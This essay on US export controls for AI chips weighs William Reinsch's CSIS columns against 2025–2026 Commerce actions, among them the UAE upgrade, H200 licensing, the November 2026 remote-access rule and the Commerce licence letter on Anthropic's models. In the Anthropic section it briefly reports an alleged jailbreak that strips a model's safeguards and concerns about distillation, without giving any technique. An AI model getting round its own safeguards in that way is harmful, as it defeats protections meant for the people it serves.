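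Most of the evidence since then points to Southeast Asia. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. One of the best-known investigations concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that officials suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges as of December 1. The debate intensified again in November 2026 when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left amid a scandal, as Chan (2026) reported in *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

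This is weak evidence that Reinsch was wrong. Saudi Arabia did not need to be on the list of five, because the older controls already required a license for it. The UAE's absence is stronger evidence, but BIS had eased controls on the country four months earlier and would have had to reverse itself to list it. Above all, few of the promised chips have had time to leak. Commerce authorized the first big shipments under the deals only in late 2025, and Humain's latest program with Nvidia, for about 27,000 chips, was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026.

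Reinsch may also have been worrying about the wrong kind of leak. He describes goods passing from one middleman to the next, which is how smugglers move components, but a chip in a large Abu Dhabi data center can serve a Chinese company over the internet without leaving the building. Freifeld reports that the licenses for G42 were contentious partly because companies like it might serve Chinese customers. BIS did not explicitly require a license for large-scale remote access of this kind until November 2026. It also matters who runs the data center. Reinsch says that most of the buyers are US companies, but he does not develop the point. If he is right, Washington can hold those buyers to its rules more easily than it could a local firm, even in a country it distrusts.

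The security terms have changed since he wrote. In July 2026 BIS let the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license. The approved companies include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other US companies operating in the country. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the only Emirati companies approved are G42 and its affiliate Core42, and their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Companies with a Chinese parent do not benefit from this change. BIS said in May 2026 guidance, described in a legal note on Mondaq, that its 2023 license requirement for them still applied, including in the UAE.

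G42's approval expires, which gives Washington some leverage over the company. But license-free access means that BIS no longer examines each sale to G42, the largest Emirati buyer, although Reinsch had asked for case-by-case analysis. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would be no more room for debate about these sales within the administration.

### Who is a trusted partner?

Reinsch admits that his own test is hard to apply. He says NATO allies generally count as both friends and trusted partners, but asks whether Turkey is a friend. India seems to be a new friend, but he asks whether that makes it a trusted partner and how long the friendship might last. The only criterion he offers for answering these questions is whether technology sent to a country is likely to stay there.

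In principle, Washington could use the test without a list of countries like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, by judging each license application on its merits. The Biden administration had been doing that in the Gulf, and it wrote the rule partly because the negotiations took months for each country. Exporters also need to know in advance where they can sell. Country-by-country analysis tends to produce a list, even when nobody intends it to.

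The Trump administration's record supports this. The administration condemned the rule for putting dozens of countries in a second tier, then sorted countries itself. It named the five diversion risks and moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a long-standing BIS category made up mainly of NATO members and other allies, but left out Saudi Arabia and Israel. The UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral agreements through which governments coordinate their export controls. Such a list is still easier to revise than the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers were, because BIS can move one country at a time and attach conditions to particular companies.

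BIS's reasons for promoting the UAE also show why Reinsch was right to ask separately whether a country is a friend and whether it can be trusted. According to Freifeld, BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Those are reasons to call the UAE a friend. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS also pointed to Emirati commitments to protect US technology, which bear on whether the technology will stay there. Senator Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family crypto company, and that concerns about diversion to China remained.

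Reinsch's test would probably have ranked countries differently from either administration. The AI Diffusion Rule put Poland and the UAE in the same middle tier, but by his reasoning Poland, a NATO ally, should have ranked well above the UAE. This is an inference from what he says about allies in general, since he has not gone through the rule's country groups.

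## What does Reinsch want in the rule's place, and what has the government done?

Reinsch has not drafted a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, and he has not proposed a country list, chip limit or licensing procedure that BIS could adopt in any of his columns. While writing about other events, he has said that officials should judge exports case by case and country by country, that companies should not have to pay for licenses, that BIS should work closely with industry and allies, and that the United States should put more effort into innovation than into holding China back. Treating these preferences as his alternative to the rule is an inference.

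### Run faster or trip the other guy

Reinsch likes to compare US competition with China to a marathon, which a runner can win only by running faster or by tripping a rival. In *Running Faster and Tripping China*, a 2022 CSIS column, he wrote that tripping is unacceptable in a real marathon but an important part of the "tool kit" in international politics. His examples of running faster came from a bill then before Congress, which included support for the chip industry and authorizations for the National Science Foundation and the national laboratories. Some members of Congress also wanted to widen controls on exports to China and give officials less discretion over licenses. Reinsch hoped those proposals would fail, so he already favored official discretion in 2022, before the AI Diffusion Rule was issued.

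### The 15 percent payment

In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would license sales of Nvidia's H20 and similar AMD chips to China. In return, the two companies would give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Reinsch responded with *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, another CSIS column.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within the limits that BIS set in 2022 and 2023. Reinsch considered this entirely predictable, because any such limit gives companies a reason to build products that fall just below it. In 1983 the United States put tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines larger than 700 cubic centimeters, and within a few months manufacturers were selling motorcycles with 695-cubic-centimeter engines.

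By inference, this point best fits the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, though Reinsch does not apply it to the rule himself. A buyer who wanted more than 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license could have set up several companies, each ordering slightly less than the limit. The motorcycle example doesn't show that limits are useless, however, because a 695cc motorcycle is nearly as good as a 700cc one, while the H20 was much weaker than the chips China could not buy.

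Reinsch thought both sides were probably wrong about the sale itself, because China was determined to develop its own advanced chips and neither refusing to sell nor selling freely would change that. He acknowledged that wide exports might still make US technology the world standard.

Reinsch was more definite about the payment, which had no precedent. The Constitution bans taxes on exports from the states. The government could argue that many of the chips ship from Taiwan, where they are made, or that it was taking a share of revenue rather than taxing exports directly. Based on earlier cases, he expected courts to reject the second argument. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government to charge for an export license, and the Taiwan argument doesn't seem to help there, since these chips need a US license wherever they are made. But it was unclear who could sue, apart from the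 two companies that had already agreed to pay.

His larger objection was ethical, that the payment signaled US national security was "up for sale". Officials had said they might extend the arrangement to other products. Reinsch called the arrangement a shakedown and argued that if big companies can buy the regulation they want, the result will be corruption and bad policy.

### H200 sales to China

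In December 2025 President Trump decided to approve licenses for stronger chips, which drew an immediate backlash from former Biden officials, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

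ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's guide, describes the strict conditions. Exporters had to show that the computing power they sent would not exceed half of what they shipped to US customers. They also had to confirm that the chips would not go to military users and describe how the buyer would keep such users from accessing them remotely.

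This was case-by-case review in form. But Reinsch's test for a trusted partner is whether technology is likely to stay where it is sent, which is little help with China because the worry there is the buyer itself. He has long said that China is both the best customer of US technology companies and their biggest threat.

The government's revenue from the sales is a clearer problem by Reinsch's standards. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and that shipments to China from third countries still faced a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore had to go through the United States first. On the day BIS released its new policy, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on such chips passing through the country. An import duty is not, on its face, an export tax or a license fee, so it may avoid both of the legal objections Reinsch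 raised in August. His ethical objection still applies, because the government earns more when it approves more sales. He mentions neither the H200 decision nor the duty in the two columns on export controls he wrote after retiring from CSIS in March 2026.

### A missing replacement and a gap in the rules

BIS had planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule with what it called a "more streamlined framework". It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulation. The blog could not explain the withdrawal. In March, Commerce denied that it was reviving the AI Diffusion Rule. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a plan to review chip exports in tiers, alongside a program to promote them. Commerce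 put the "flood the zone" approach into practice on March 16 by inviting groups of US companies to propose packages of AI technology for export.

Without a replacement rule, exports to countries covered by the older controls still needed a license, but exports to most other countries did not. This was less review than Reinsch had asked for, and it left a gap that BIS tried to close on May 31 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

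The problem came from how the AI Diffusion Rule was drafted. The rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent into its new worldwide requirement, at least for the most powerful chips. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the 2023 requirement had gone too. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to obtain the chips. BIS replied that the requirement had applied all along, but it let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

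Reinsch does not discuss the guidance, but it is a good example of the drafting mistakes he had warned about in January 2025. BIS took more than a year to clear up this mistake.

### The controls on Anthropic's models

Two weeks after that guidance, the government used export controls in a new way. In a June 2026 letter, Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that any foreign person would need a license to access its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (S&P Global, 2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a fear that China might copy the technology through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. David Sacks said the government had also learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to remove the model's safeguards. He alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the risk minor and refused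 to fix it.

Within about two weeks, Commerce had exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On July 1, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that both models were expected to return to service.

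The AI Diffusion Rule restricted the export of model weights but let foreign customers use a model over the internet. The letter restricted use itself, even by foreigners inside the United States. The rule's control on weights also had a published threshold and exceptions and applied to every developer of a large closed model, while the letter was private and concerned one company. Chris McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk that the administration imposed these controls while declining to enforce the Biden-era ones. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to.

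In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch left the details of the case to three CSIS colleagues and explained why he thinks export controls disappoint everyone. He argues that buyers who cannot get US technology turn to something inferior, and other countries start to develop their own. He says this happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites, high performance computers, encryption and semiconductors. In his view, supporters of strict controls wrongly assume that US technology will always be the best.

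Reinsch writes that supporters of wide exports ignore the likelihood that some of the technology will end up in China and Russia. Such leakage made little difference when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, but it can now matter a great deal because China is so close behind in AI.

He was no more hopeful about technical fixes. He expected Anthropic to add enough testing and cyber defenses to satisfy the government, but said no fix is ever permanent or foolproof. He saw "no clear better choice" and returned to his marathon comparison, saying that running faster "has always been the better answer".

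### Does this undercut case-by-case review?

In May 2025, Reinsch recommended case-by-case review even though some technology would inevitably leak. A year later, he thought leaks could do much more damage, which makes case-by-case review harder to defend. He doesn't say whether he still recommends it.

The two columns are consistent if "does not work" means that controls alone cannot keep the United States ahead. Reinsch had said in April 2025 that controls can succeed by making an adversary's program slower and more expensive. On that reading, officials should use case-by-case review to gain time, and innovation decides who wins. In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) similarly argues that controls can delay China, but that the United States needs to pair targeted restrictions with steady investment in innovation.

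Even then, the method suits chips better than AI models. Officials can check the buyer, quantity and destination of a chip order, but no agency could examine a popular model's millions of users one at a time.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. Suppliers now need a license to send such chips to any data center that they know will provide computing power equal to more than about 760 H100s (12 million TPP) to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centers already serving such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted systems that recommend products or posts in online shops and on social media.

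The rule also requires licenses for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. US companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Commerce can add more countries, and it threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

Reinsch discussed remote access on his podcast the following week, but his columns on export controls do not assess the rule. Judged by the standards in those columns, the rule's substance is close to what he wants. BIS reviews the data center licenses case by case, and it chose the five countries for their risk of diversion. The motorcycle example suggests that some operators will now offer Chinese customers just under 12 million TPP. BIS anticipated part of this by counting linked data centers as one, though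 Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the counting method.

The rule that Reinsch criticized in January 2025, however, gave companies 120 days to comment before they had to comply. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce issued the new 132-page rule without any prior notice or comment. BIS's own experts did not draft it. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that, in the fellow's experience, this had never happened before.

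The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diversion, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). So the administration may have had reason to go around BIS, but in doing so it gave up the consultation that Reinsch thinks catches mistakes.

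How much could a strict policy achieve? Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compared two courses. Under the strict one, Washington enforces the remote access rule, stops smuggling and cancels the H200 licenses. Under the looser one, Chinese companies may rent US chips through American cloud providers. The research firm estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use:

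| US policy | China expands chip production slowly | China expands it quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Looser, transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |

The strict policy does better in both columns, so holding China back seems to work better than Reinsch allows. He would presumably reply that strict controls spur China to build faster. If they turned a slow expansion into a quick one, the United States would end up with 5 times China's computing power under either policy. But that reply conflicts with his August 2025 column, where he wrote that denying China technology would not change its plans.

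### Can BIS handle case-by-case review?

The most detailed alternative to Reinsch's approach came out five days before the withdrawal. In the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the proposal was to keep the three groups of countries but correct the rule's mistakes:

- The favored group would grow to include the whole EU, Switzerland, Iceland and Israel, and other countries could negotiate their way in.
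- The limit on chips a company in the middle group could buy without a license would fall from 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to about 300, then double annually for three years. This would make it harder to collect chips through shell companies.
- India would get a higher cap than other countries in the middle group.
- Large US cloud providers could put more than 7 percent of their computing power in one middle-group country, as long as they respected an overall limit.

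Carnegie's analysts also considered negotiating with each country separately, which is closer to what Reinsch wants. They warned that the government would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions with too few people to handle them, and that without general policies to guide officials, the approach would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". Four departments can review an application, ask for more information and argue over conditions, and a dispute can in theory go as far as the president.

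Reinsch has since provided some of the best evidence for that warning. In *Management Matters*, a CSIS column he wrote after retiring, he says that BIS forced out experienced officials and that the under secretary now insists on reviewing every application. In a CSIS survey, more than half of the respondents from the chip industry reported average waits of over 180 days, twice the legal limit. He writes that the only reliable way to get a decision is for a senior executive to meet the under secretary in person. This is awkward for Reinsch, who wants judgment in place of fixed rules, because discretion also gives well-connected companies an advantage.

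He considers two other mistakes even more serious. BIS told its staff not to keep in touch with companies, even though companies know the technology best and are the first to see suspicious orders. It also stopped attending meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, and limited staff travel to talk to foreign governments. Quoting a former head of BIS, he says that controls other producers do not match amount to "damming half the river".

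Reinsch presents all this as bad management and leaves policy for another column. He ran the bureau for years, so his view that it could do much better deserves weight. But better management would solve only part of the problem. The Biden administration also took months to help arrange the G42 deal, before any of the changes he describes, and the November 2026 rule has given BIS five more countries and a new class of data centers to review. Carnegie's plan would need fewer decisions because it settles most small orders and most sales to allies in advance. Reinsch's approach probably needs something similar, since BIS can examine difficult exports closely only if a general rule lets it skip the easy ones.
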